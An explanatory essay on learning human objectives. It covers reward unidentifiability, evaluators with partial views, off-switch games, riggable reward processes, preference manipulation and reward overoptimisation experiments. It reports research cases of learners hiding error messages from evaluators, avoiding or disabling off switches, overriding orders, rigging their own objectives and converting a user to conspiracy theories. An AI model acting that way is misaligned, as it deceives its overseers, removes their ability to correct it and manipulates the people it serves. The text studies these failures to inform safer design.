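Any reward function can be made to fit any behaviour, and the proof takes one line. Choose any reward function $R$ and any policy $\pi$, and let $p$ be the planner that produces $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Then $p(R) = \pi$. A person who carefully files her tax forms might therefore want them shredded but have a planner that makes her file them. Watching her for longer wouldn't help, because the proof holds even if the observer knows her complete policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise.

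Scientists who face too many explanations usually prefer the simpler ones. A standard measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the explanation. But Armstrong and Mindermann give three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any explanation can be:

| Planner | Reward function | What this says about the owner |
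|---|---|---|
| Always produces $\pi$ | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and acts out of habit |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does at every moment |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and always makes the worst choice |

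Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for $\pi$. Each of these three explanations is that program plus a few lines. A realistic explanation probably has to be longer, because it must also specify how strong each of her biases is. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic explanation is longer but don't prove it, because nobody has a formal definition of a realistic explanation.

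Ruling out those three would still leave the exact opposite of the true objective. Suppose $(p, R)$ is the correct explanation. Define $-p$ as the planner that reverses the sign of the reward function it receives and then does what $p$ would do, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. It follows that

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

The reversed explanation describes someone who wants the opposite of everything the owner wants and gets every decision backwards. It predicts her behaviour perfectly and adds only two minus signs to the program. A preference for simplicity can't reliably exclude it, and a robot that accepted it would try to do what she likes least. (Someone could invent a programming language in which the correct explanation has a one-letter name, but she would have to know the explanation already.)

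### Are ordinary assumptions enough?

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a learner needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, and that these can't be deduced from behaviour alone. They also argue that people must already share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about what somebody else wants.

Designers usually make such an assumption without drawing attention to it. In Jeon and colleagues' formula, the probability of a choice depends on $e^{\beta r}$, which stays the same if $\beta$ and $r$ both change sign. Choices alone therefore can't show whether a person tends to pick what she wants or what she hates. The learner excludes the second possibility only because its designer assumed that $\beta$ is positive. That assumption is hardly controversial for an owner pressing a button marked "good", and it rules out the reversed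 objective.

Ordinary assumptions help less when a choice could reflect either taste or error. Someone who presses the snooze button every morning may enjoy the extra sleep or may be failing to get up. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who calls Bob's bet with a strong poker hand. She may want his money and expect to win, or want to flatter him and expect to lose. The two objectives are exact opposites in this hand. Her behaviour on other occasions, such as when she already knows Bob's cards, would help, but only with further assumptions about how she acts then. Asking her helps only if she knows her own motives and answers honestly.

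People also disagree about such cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite research in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a famous decision puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

The theorem rules out learning what people want from their behaviour alone, but no practical method attempts that. Shared assumptions are probably enough for a machine that clears a table. They are less reliable for one that manages someone's diet or spending, because her friends might disagree about which of her choices are mistakes. If the designer makes a wrong assumption there, more data about her behaviour won't reveal the error.

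### A teacher who sees only part of what happened

Even a teacher who makes no mistakes can send misleading signals if she can't see the whole result. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study an AI assistant that installs software while a human evaluator reads only the log. The assistant first installs a driver, which always works and earns 1 point. It can then stop, or try to install a second program worth 10 points. A failed attempt loses 5 points. If the assistant suppresses error messages, a failure loses 6 points, because the evaluator would dislike the concealment, but it leaves no trace in the log.

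Suppose the second installation works one time in five. If the log mentions only the driver, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant stopped there (worth 1) or hid a failure (worth −5). Suppose she considers these equally likely and gives such a log the average, −2. Lang and colleagues' formulas then give these results:

| What the assistant does | Average rating | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
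| Stops after the driver | −2.0 | 1.0 |
| Tries the second program and shows any errors | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Tries the second program and hides any errors | 0.6 | −1.8 |

The ratings put the three policies in exactly the wrong order. Hiding errors earns 11 points in the one attempt out of five that works and −2 in the other four, an average of 0.6. Stopping earns −2 every time. An assistant trained on these ratings would learn to hide its failures, although she would prefer it not to make the attempt.

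Making the evaluator more suspicious doesn't fix this. If she thinks a bare log is more than five-sixths likely to conceal a failure, training selects the attempt that shows its errors, which is still worse than stopping. With these odds, training never selects stopping, however suspicious she is, because stopping always produces a bare log, whereas an attempt with hidden errors produces one only when it fails.

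Lang and colleagues give names to two ways in which such training goes wrong. In deceptive inflation, a policy gets a better rating while making the evaluator overestimate it more. In overjustification, a policy makes the evaluator underestimate it less, but does worse work as a result. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. Neither definition requires the machine to intend anything. If what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, they prove that a policy that is best according to the ratings but not in truth must show at least one of the two, compared with a truly best policy that the ratings reject. (Later experiments test whether language models learn to mislead real evaluators.)

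Their main remedy is to tell the learner what the evaluator believes when she sees each log. The learner can then treat the −2 as an average over two possible events. In four small simulated tests, a learner with a correct model of these beliefs found the best policy three times, and a standard learner never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the evaluator's choices didn't contain enough information to guarantee it.

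The missing information concerns events that look the same to her. When the second installation succeeds, the log is identical whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors. If she considers the two cases equally likely, her choices depend only on the average of their values. The true values, 10 for each, fit her choices, but so do 30 for a success with errors suppressed and −10 for a success without suppression. A learner that settled on the second pair would expect 2.2 points from suppressing errors and only 1 from stopping, so it would hide its failures even with a perfect model of her beliefs.

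Without this ambiguity, small errors in the model of the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred objective. A designer still has to find out what she believes, and people don't form beliefs about the complete state of a computer. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about the few features they care about. The researchers also mention adding some evaluations in which the evaluator sees everything, which take more resources than the others. Where resources allow, this removes the cause of the problem.

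### Pooling feedback from people who disagree

Developers of language models usually train one reward model on many people's choices, and its input doesn't include who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as the person's identity, instructions or knowledge. They prove that when there is hidden context, standard training ranks options by how often each one beats the others on average, provided the data covers all pairs equally, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count.

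Their proof includes an example with three options, which could be long, medium and short replies from a chatbot. Three groups of users value them as follows:

| Users | Long | Medium | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

Long replies win 60% of their comparisons against both medium and short ones. Medium replies win 40% against long ones and 90% against short ones, an average of 65%. The reward model therefore scores medium replies highest, although most users prefer long ones and the average value of a long reply is more than twice as high. If the developers had left short replies out of the data, long replies would have scored highest.

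The rule also rewards dishonesty. If the 60% who like long replies pretended to prefer short replies to medium ones, medium replies would win only 35% of their comparisons, and long replies would come first.

When there are only two options, pooling follows the majority, even if the minority has much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose reading about it is worth −1 point to each of these users, who make up 80% of the total, and 20 points to each of the rest. Including the information would benefit users by 3.2 points on average, but four out of five choices would be against it.

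No method can reliably recover the average from such choices alone. Suppose half the users prefer a new reply to the old one by 3 points and the other half prefer the old one by 1. The new reply is better by 1 point on average. If the strengths are swapped, it is worse by 1 point on average, but the users' choices split evenly in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't claim that the average is always the right goal, since maximising it could let a few people with extreme preferences decide for everyone.

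People who want the same thing can also disagree because they have different information. For example, if only a minority of crowdworkers check the web addresses in a reply, the pooled data can favour broken ones. One side is right, but the reward model cannot identify which.

Pooling is generally harmless when the hidden context acts like random noise that is independent and of the same kind for each option, because the learned ranking then matches the average. Occasional slips by crowdworkers might fit that description, but differences in taste or income usually don't, because they push many people's choices in the same direction.

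Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the reward model to predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number. A wide range indicates disagreement between people or between the criteria they used. They tested this on Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harm. The type of request often revealed which criterion the crowdworkers had used, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. With a single criterion, the replies accounted for 77% to 89% of the variation in predicted scores. With the two mixed, this fell to 53%, so the method detected the disagreement.

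They then tested reward models on 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are requests worded to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful reply higher in 25.1% of pairs. A model that predicted a range of scores for each reply, and ranked replies by the bottom 1% of that range, did so in 13.4%. On ordinary requests, it picked the more helpful reply 66.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

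This caution works well when the designers already know that one criterion should prevail, as in the jailbreak test. It is less suitable for differences in taste. In the example of the three reply lengths, it would lead to short replies, because no group values them below 2, even though they have the lowest average.

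## Theory: a learner that can influence its teacher

The results so far assume that the learner cannot influence its teacher's signals. But a learner that acts between lessons can affect which signals it receives, whether it keeps receiving them, and sometimes what its teacher wants.

### The incentive to stop further learning

Suppose the table-clearing robot has learned "remove whatever is on the table" and can predict that its owner will correct it when she sees it take a tax form. On each of the next 100 evenings, the table will hold four dishes and one paper. The robot currently estimates that removing any object is worth 1 point, so 100 evenings without a correction are worth 500 points. If she corrects it after the first evening, it will leave the other 99 papers and collect only 401 points. A plan that prevents the correction, such as working only while she is out, can therefore score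 up to 99 points more. This happens because the robot judges every possible future by its present estimate, including futures in which it would have a better one.

Many learners don't plan this way. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that methods such as Q-learning in effect assume that they will always act on their own best estimates, so they ignore the possibility that someone will change their policy. The incentive appears in learners that look ahead and can predict how a correction would affect them. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes an earlier definition of a corrigible system as one that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention" despite such incentives.

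### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed making the robot uncertain about the objective, so that a human's decision to stop it becomes useful evidence. The model is an assistance game with a single decision. The robot can act at once and bypass its off switch, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off is worth 0, and only the human knows what the action is worth.

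Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +6 with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth

$$0.6 \times 6 - 0.4 \times 8 = 0.4$$

A human who never errs allows the action only when it is worth +6, so waiting is worth $0.6 \times 6 = 3.6$. The robot gains 3.2 by leaving the switch alone, because the human prevents the bad outcome. A robot that was certain of the +6 would gain nothing by waiting, and would do worse if the human might stop it by mistake.

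Real people do make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability $e$ in either case, waiting is worth

$$0.6(1-e) \times 6 - 0.4e \times 8 = 3.6 - 6.8e$$

This is more than 0.4 as long as $e$ is below about 0.47, so the human only has to do slightly better than chance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use a model in which mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise, as in Jeon and colleagues' formula. With $\beta = 0.25$ in that formula, the human wrongly stops the good action 18% of the time and wrongly allows the bad one 12% of the time, and waiting is still worth about 2.6.

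As the robot becomes more confident, it has reason to wait only for a human who makes fewer errors. Suppose experience has raised its probability for +6 to 99%. Acting at once is then worth 5.86 and waiting is worth $5.94 - 6.02e$, so waiting is better only if the human errs less than about 1.3% of the time. Sometimes this is desirable, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let its passenger switch it off. But a robot that has confidently learned the wrong objective also loses its reason to wait, even though its owner needs to stop it.

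A designer could keep the robot deferential by exaggerating its uncertainty, but the robot would then be worse at choosing which actions to propose. In the paper's simulations, this problem grew with the number of actions available. The model also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot has other sources, it might do better to disable the switch, find out what the action is worth, and then decide.

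*The Off-Switch Game* covers a single decision, while a teacher makes many. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds a step before that decision, in which the human communicates a preference and the robot uses it to estimate her objective. The paper proves that when the human isn't fully rational, a robot without uncertainty will disable its off switch. It leaves the repeated version of the game to future work.

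### When obedience costs value

A robot that learns from orders can eventually make better decisions than the person giving them. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives an order at every step and infers the human's objective from all her orders so far. They prove that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the human always gives the best order. In the long run, it obeys only the orders that are best for her. If an owner has told her robot forty times to put the glasses on the shelf and once, absent-mindedly, to put them on the floor, she is better off if it ignores the mistaken order.

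This argument for disobedience fails if the robot cannot represent what matters, like the arm that had no way to represent paper. A robot that can represent only how many objects it removes would treat the order "take the three dishes and leave the form" as a mistake and override it. In simulations with ten possible actions, robots with missing features were less obedient than they should have been, and some did worse than a robot that always followed orders. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient than necessary at first, but their performance did not suffer in the end.

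Milli and colleagues also give the robot a way to detect missing features. It obeys the first ten orders regardless, and checks whether an objective fitted to each order alone would have led it to obey that order. If its features are adequate, this should nearly always be the case. If it often isn't, the robot keeps obeying after the trial period. In simulations, this helped robots with missing features and did not worsen the others' performance once the trial period ended. The researchers recommend that designers err on the side of obedience for now.

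### Mistakes in the learner's assumptions

In the off-switch game, the robot's probabilities are correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when they aren't (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name of the assistance game). In its example, a robot chooses between a safe route worth 1 and a risky route that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which. But in 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the robot calculate the risky route's two possible values as 2 and 54.

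A robot with this error takes the risky route whatever the human orders, since both values are higher than 1. In 5% of games this loses 50 points, an average loss of 2.5 per game. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected result is negative regardless of what the human does. Adding an off switch halfway along the risky route doesn't help because, although the robot is uncertain about the objective, continuing is better under every objective it considers.

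Wiring the robot to obey the off switch raises the expected result to 0.9, because the human can then stop a faulty robot before it does damage. But if the robot can reach the same outcome by a path without a switch, a faulty robot will take it. Carey also tries giving the robot a reward equal to whatever it expects to lose when someone switches it off. This works if avoiding the switch lowers the robot's reward even slightly, but fails if avoiding the switch raises it even slightly.

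Carey invented these games to show that such failures are possible, so they aren't evidence of how common the failures would be. He argues more broadly that an off switch is meant for situations where everything else has gone wrong, so it should depend on one small, carefully checked component rather than on the whole reward function and every starting probability being right.

### When human and machine see different things

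Even a correctly programmed robot with a faultless human may have reason not to wait. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that has received some code for deleting a user's files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

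| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, because the code is worth −1 to her on average. A user with version 2.0 should agree. Over the four combinations this averages $(-1 + 5)/4 = 1$. But the assistant can do better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code, which averages $(3 - 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75$. The best policy therefore bypasses the user half the time, even though she and the assistant want the same thing and neither makes mistakes.

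Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, it can safely make all the decisions. If the assistant could report the type of code, it could always defer, and the average would rise to 2. Partial improvements have less predictable effects. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asked when the user knew only the first digit of her version number, but stopped asking about one type of code once she knew the full number. Letting the assistant send limited messages can also make it defer less.

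The user in this example gains when the assistant acts without waiting, so a failure to wait isn't always harmful. But she can't tell just from the fact that it didn't wait whether the assistant had useful private information or a wrong estimate of what she wants.

### Ranking deference above the task

These objections have led some researchers to stop relying on uncertainty. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, scores an assistant on five things, in order of importance: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for a failure to defer.

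If the task is worth at most 8 points either way and we ignore the three middle items, the assistant gains $\alpha$ for waiting and loses $\alpha$ for not waiting. Any $\alpha$ above 8 then makes waiting the best choice, whatever the assistant believes about the task, and even when the human has poor judgement or knows less than the assistant. In the earlier game, waiting is worth −0.48 when the human errs 60% of the time, but this assistant would still wait. Nayebi proves that an assistant can be corrigible without benefiting its user. His guarantee of a benefit requires that the user stop every action she should expect to be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown itself do no harm on average.

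The scheme still requires teaching, because in practice the assistant would have to learn what counts as deferring or telling the truth. Nayebi's bound on failures for a single decision assumes that the learned scores are nearly correct for every possible course of events, including situations that never came up in training, like the evening with the tax form.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a machine with a settled goal will treat human override as something to minimise, and it presents the off-switch game as the strongest reply to this argument. It also grants that training might make deference a stable habit, in which case it predicts resistance only where the habit fails to carry over to new situations. *The Oversight Game* (2025) addresses the more practical problem of when to call on a human whose time is limited, without trying to infer what she wants. Neither approach helps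 if a correction is ambiguous. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when a human's action is equally sensible under two goals, the learner can remain uncertain which goal is right even if the human never errs.

### Learning processes that the learner can steer

In the off-switch game, the human's decision reveals something about a value the action already has, but in other learning processes the human's answer determines what the objective will be. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent which career to aim for. Success as a banker would earn the child 10 points and success as a doctor only 1, and whichever parent the child asks decides which career it should pursue. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can choose its own objective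 by asking the mother.

Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable. A process is unriggable if the expected reward function is the same for every policy $\pi$ the learner might follow:

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\, \mathbb{E}[R \mid h] \quad \text{does not depend on } \pi$$

Here $h$ is a complete history of what the learner did and observed, and $\mathbb{E}[R \mid h]$ is the average of the reward functions it might end up with after that history. Asking the mother leads to the banker's reward function and asking the father leads to the doctor's, so the child's process fails the test. The process would pass if each parent's answer depended on a separate coin toss.

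A learner with a riggable process may do things that are bad under every objective it is considering. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking the mother. It will still ask her, because $10 - 1 = 9$ is more than the 1 point it would get after asking the father. Yet a would-be banker and a would-be doctor would both have done better without the penalty. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never accepts such a guaranteed loss.

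The learner may also avoid asking. In a simulated grid, a program could collect money (the banker's goal) or a stethoscope (the doctor's), and each step reduced its score by 0.1. Both parents would have said "doctor", and the program had this information. But until it asked, its reward was the average of the two objectives, so it went straight to the money for a nominal score of $0.5 \times 10 - 0.1 = 4.9$. By the doctor's objective it scored −0.1, when it could have scored 0.9.

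A learner can also exploit an unriggable process. For example, a chess program might play white or black depending on a coin toss, with the aim of winning. Before the toss, it can reverse its objective so that it will aim to lose. Its expected reward function doesn't change, because "white wins" and "black wins" are still equally likely to be the goal. But losing on purpose is easy, so the program reverses its objective. To rule this out, the process must be uninfluenceable, meaning that the objective depends only on facts about the world that the learner can discover but not change. The child's process would be uninfluenceable if the parents always agreed, since asking either one would reveal their shared view.

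Armstrong and colleagues give a method for making any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose someone tells a machine to maximise whatever reward function a person will write down and seal in an envelope an hour from now. The machine could write the note itself. It would gain nothing by forging the note if the instruction instead referred to what the person would have written had nobody switched the machine on. In the grid, a program that followed the answer the mother would have given went straight to the stethoscope. That program already knew what she would have said, but a real machine would have to estimate what people would have wanted in a world without it.

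The researchers acknowledge that a process which people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". Continuing correction lets the owner repair a mistaken objective, but it therefore also gives a sufficiently far-sighted learner a way to influence the repair.

### Objectives that interaction changes

People change their minds about what they want, sometimes because of the machines they use, so there may be no settled answer for a machine to discover. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting the person's reward function change over time, partly in response to what the machine does.

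In their main example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them and rates the first one −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further one +100. His ratings total +100 after three rounds, so a system that maximises the sum of his ratings as he gives them will convert him whenever it plans more than two rounds ahead. No policy is best by the standards of both the original Bob, who would never want to see such material, and the converted Bob, who always would.

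Which Bob should the system serve? Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible answers:

| Standard | Whose preferences count | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to everything before | Ignores earlier objections to manipulation |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early views and make the later person miserable |
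| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the machine | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and can still influence them |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the machine may not alter how they develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, one step ahead | Still allows clickbait, and limits what the machine can do |
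| Privileged reward | One set that somebody judges correct | Somebody has to choose it, and it can still lead to unwanted influence |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | May permit only inaction |

Using the person's initial preferences is not a safe way to prevent influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man most wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A machine that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though each step is worth −10 points by his later judgement.

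ParetoUD, the researchers' own proposal, accepts a policy only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as the machine doing nothing. Among those policies, it chooses one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. A maths tutor might pass if the pupil would be glad of the lessons both before and after taking them. For Bob's recommender, the only policy that passes is leaving him alone.

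Shortening the machine's planning horizon isn't a general solution either. A system that plans only one round ahead has no incentive to convert Bob, but it may serve clickbait, which gets attention now and reduces trust later. A system with a longer horizon can account for that loss of trust, but slower forms of manipulation also become worthwhile.

Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods already resemble some of these standards. Recommenders that maximise clicks come close to real-time reward. Training a language model on people's verdicts about finished replies is closer to final reward, since a reply can gain by flattering or persuading its judge. (Later experiments test whether models learn to manipulate simulated users.)

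The examples are tiny, and each shows only that a standard can fail somewhere. They also assume that the machine knows exactly how people's preferences would change. This assumption strengthens the conclusion, because even with that knowledge a designer would still have to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. That decision may hardly matter for the table-clearing robot, which is unlikely to change its owner's preferences much, but it matters much more for a chatbot that she consults every day about her marriage.

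### Are preferences the right target?

All eight standards measure success by somebody's preferences at some time. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) deny that preferences adequately represent human values. A preference ranks one option above another without giving the reason. Suppose the owner wants her tax form left on the table because she has to sign it. A learner needs to know that reason, and not only her ranking, to work out that she won't mind losing last year's form. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from such reasons and values, often on the spot, so a machine that has to handle new situations needs to learn those reasons and values.

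They also argue that some values have no common scale. A person might have to choose between staying poor in a democracy and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option and still not consider them equal. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary abroad would decide the matter, but it may well not. A reward function has to rank the two options or score them equally, so a machine that maximises it could steer her towards a choice she hasn't made.

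Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe an incentive for an assistant with many uses that is much like the child's reason to ask the mother. If the assistant's reward depends on what its user has asked for, and it tries to maximise the total over all her requests, it has a reason to persuade her to ask for easier things. One proposed remedy is an assistant that has preferences within each task but none between tasks, though they say it remains unclear how to build one at scale.

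They would replace preferences as the target with standards suited to a machine's role, such as those of a good assistant, and the people affected would negotiate these standards. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) also criticises current training for treating preferences as uniform and unchanging. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) also rejects preferences as the target but objects to relying on negotiation, because people with harmful values may endorse those values when they negotiate. It proposes a minimum standard that nobody's preferences can override, which raises the question of who sets it.

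There is a good case for keeping preferences as a working model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept reward functions for limited systems and narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade quality against cost or time against comfort. A reward function is also compact and, unlike a long list of separate judgements, guides the learner in new situations. People would still have to convey a standard for good assistants to the machine through ratings, comparisons, examples or written descriptions, all of which can be ambiguous or mistaken.

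How well the model works therefore depends on the task. The owner of the table-clearing robot can easily weigh clean plates against safe papers, and a reward function can represent that trade-off. If she asked a machine whether to emigrate, the machine would need a way to represent that she hasn't decided, and to help her think without deciding for her.

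## Experiments in which the true objective is known

Researchers who train a machine on people's feedback can rarely measure how far its behaviour departs from what those people wanted, because nobody can write the objective down in full. To make this measurable, researchers can choose the objective themselves. They fix a reward function, generate the feedback from it, hide it from the learner and use it to score the trained policy. Christiano and colleagues did this when they hid the scores of Atari games. Researchers can then measure the gap exactly and, if they change one part of the experiment at a time, get some idea of what widens it.

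### How far to pursue a learned reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this design to measure overoptimisation in language models. They replaced the human with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on comparisons its contractors made for InstructGPT. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels.

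The researchers then used reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ to get higher scores from the small reward models. With best-of-$n$, the language model stays unchanged. It writes $n$ replies to each request, and the researchers keep the one that the small reward model scores highest.

To compare light and heavy optimisation, Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved from where it started. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of the logarithm that developers use as a penalty in RLHF. For best-of-$n$ it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Writing $d$ for its square root, they found that these curves fit the gold score:

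$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-$n$. Picking the best of 10 replies then raises the true reward by 0.83 points, and picking the best of 148 raises it by 1 point, the maximum. Picking the best of 60,000 raises it by only 0.66 points, although the small reward model scores these replies highest.

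Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-$n$ curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is better evidence for the curve than a good fit to data they already had.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't help, while using four times as many comparisons helped a lot. A larger policy gained less from training because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

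The usual safeguard did less than its popularity suggests. Adding the KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early, and at any given divergence the policy was no better for it. (Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.)

Part of the gap comes from ordinary measurement error. If a learned score is the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both follow bell curves centred on zero, then a reply with a learned score of $\hat x$ has an expected true reward of

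$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}\,\hat x$$

When the variances are equal, half of any apparent gain is real. Under this formula the true reward keeps rising with the learned score, only more slowly, so this kind of noise can't explain why the gold score eventually fell. The reward model must also have made other kinds of error, such as being especially inaccurate on the unusual replies that heavy optimisation produces.

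### More comparisons and fresher ones

The same curve appears in methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to results from such methods, using GPT-4's judgments of the replies as the measure of true quality. Long replies were one suspected cause, but correcting for length didn't remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

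Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer one. They prove, for a simplified model of training, that

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the permitted divergence, $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards among possible replies and $p$ is the share of replies that could answer a given request. The reasoning resembles picking the tallest person from a crowd. The best of $m$ random draws from a bell curve exceeds the average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$, and $M$ comparisons can give information about at most $2M$ replies. If all of those replies were relevant, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the ceiling from about $3.8\sigma$ to $5.2\sigma$. That is 37% more gain for 500 times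 the data.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller learned reward models. Over the same range of data, the square root of $\log M$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the smallest reward model's peak score, plain $\log M$ for 99.0%, and growth in proportion to $M$ for 57%. The exact formula is therefore less certain than the finding that returns diminish very quickly.

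These are also the best scores on each curve, which Aouad and colleagues found by consulting the gold model. A developer training on human feedback has no gold model, so can't tell when to stop. The theorem also doesn't explain why true reward falls past the peak, because it assumes a reward model that makes the best possible use of its data. Optimizing harder against such a model never lowers true reward.

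Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether collecting new comparisons as the policy changes prevents overoptimisation, using four rounds of training and a simulated labeller. Overoptimisation tended to shrink with each round, but most methods improved little after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every method tested. Training on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked far better than training on only the newest ones. Restarting each round from the original language model was safer than continuing from the latest policy, which often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

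### Reward models that learn the wrong features

A reward model can predict comparisons very well and still lead to terrible behaviour. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks. A program made every comparison from a known reward function. The researchers then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one:

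| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

A weak training algorithm can't explain the failures, because in all three tasks the bad policy trained on the learned reward function scored higher under that function than the good policy did.

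In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon towards the back of the head almost always brought it closer. The reward model learned to reward how far back the spoon was instead of how close it was to the mouth. If such a model scores a spoon 10 centimetres in front of the mouth at −10 and a spoon at the mouth at 0, it scores a spoon 10 centimetres behind the mouth at +10. The robot therefore carried the food past the person's face and behind their head. In the reaching task, fast movement was weakly correlated with success, and the robot folded its arm and spun.

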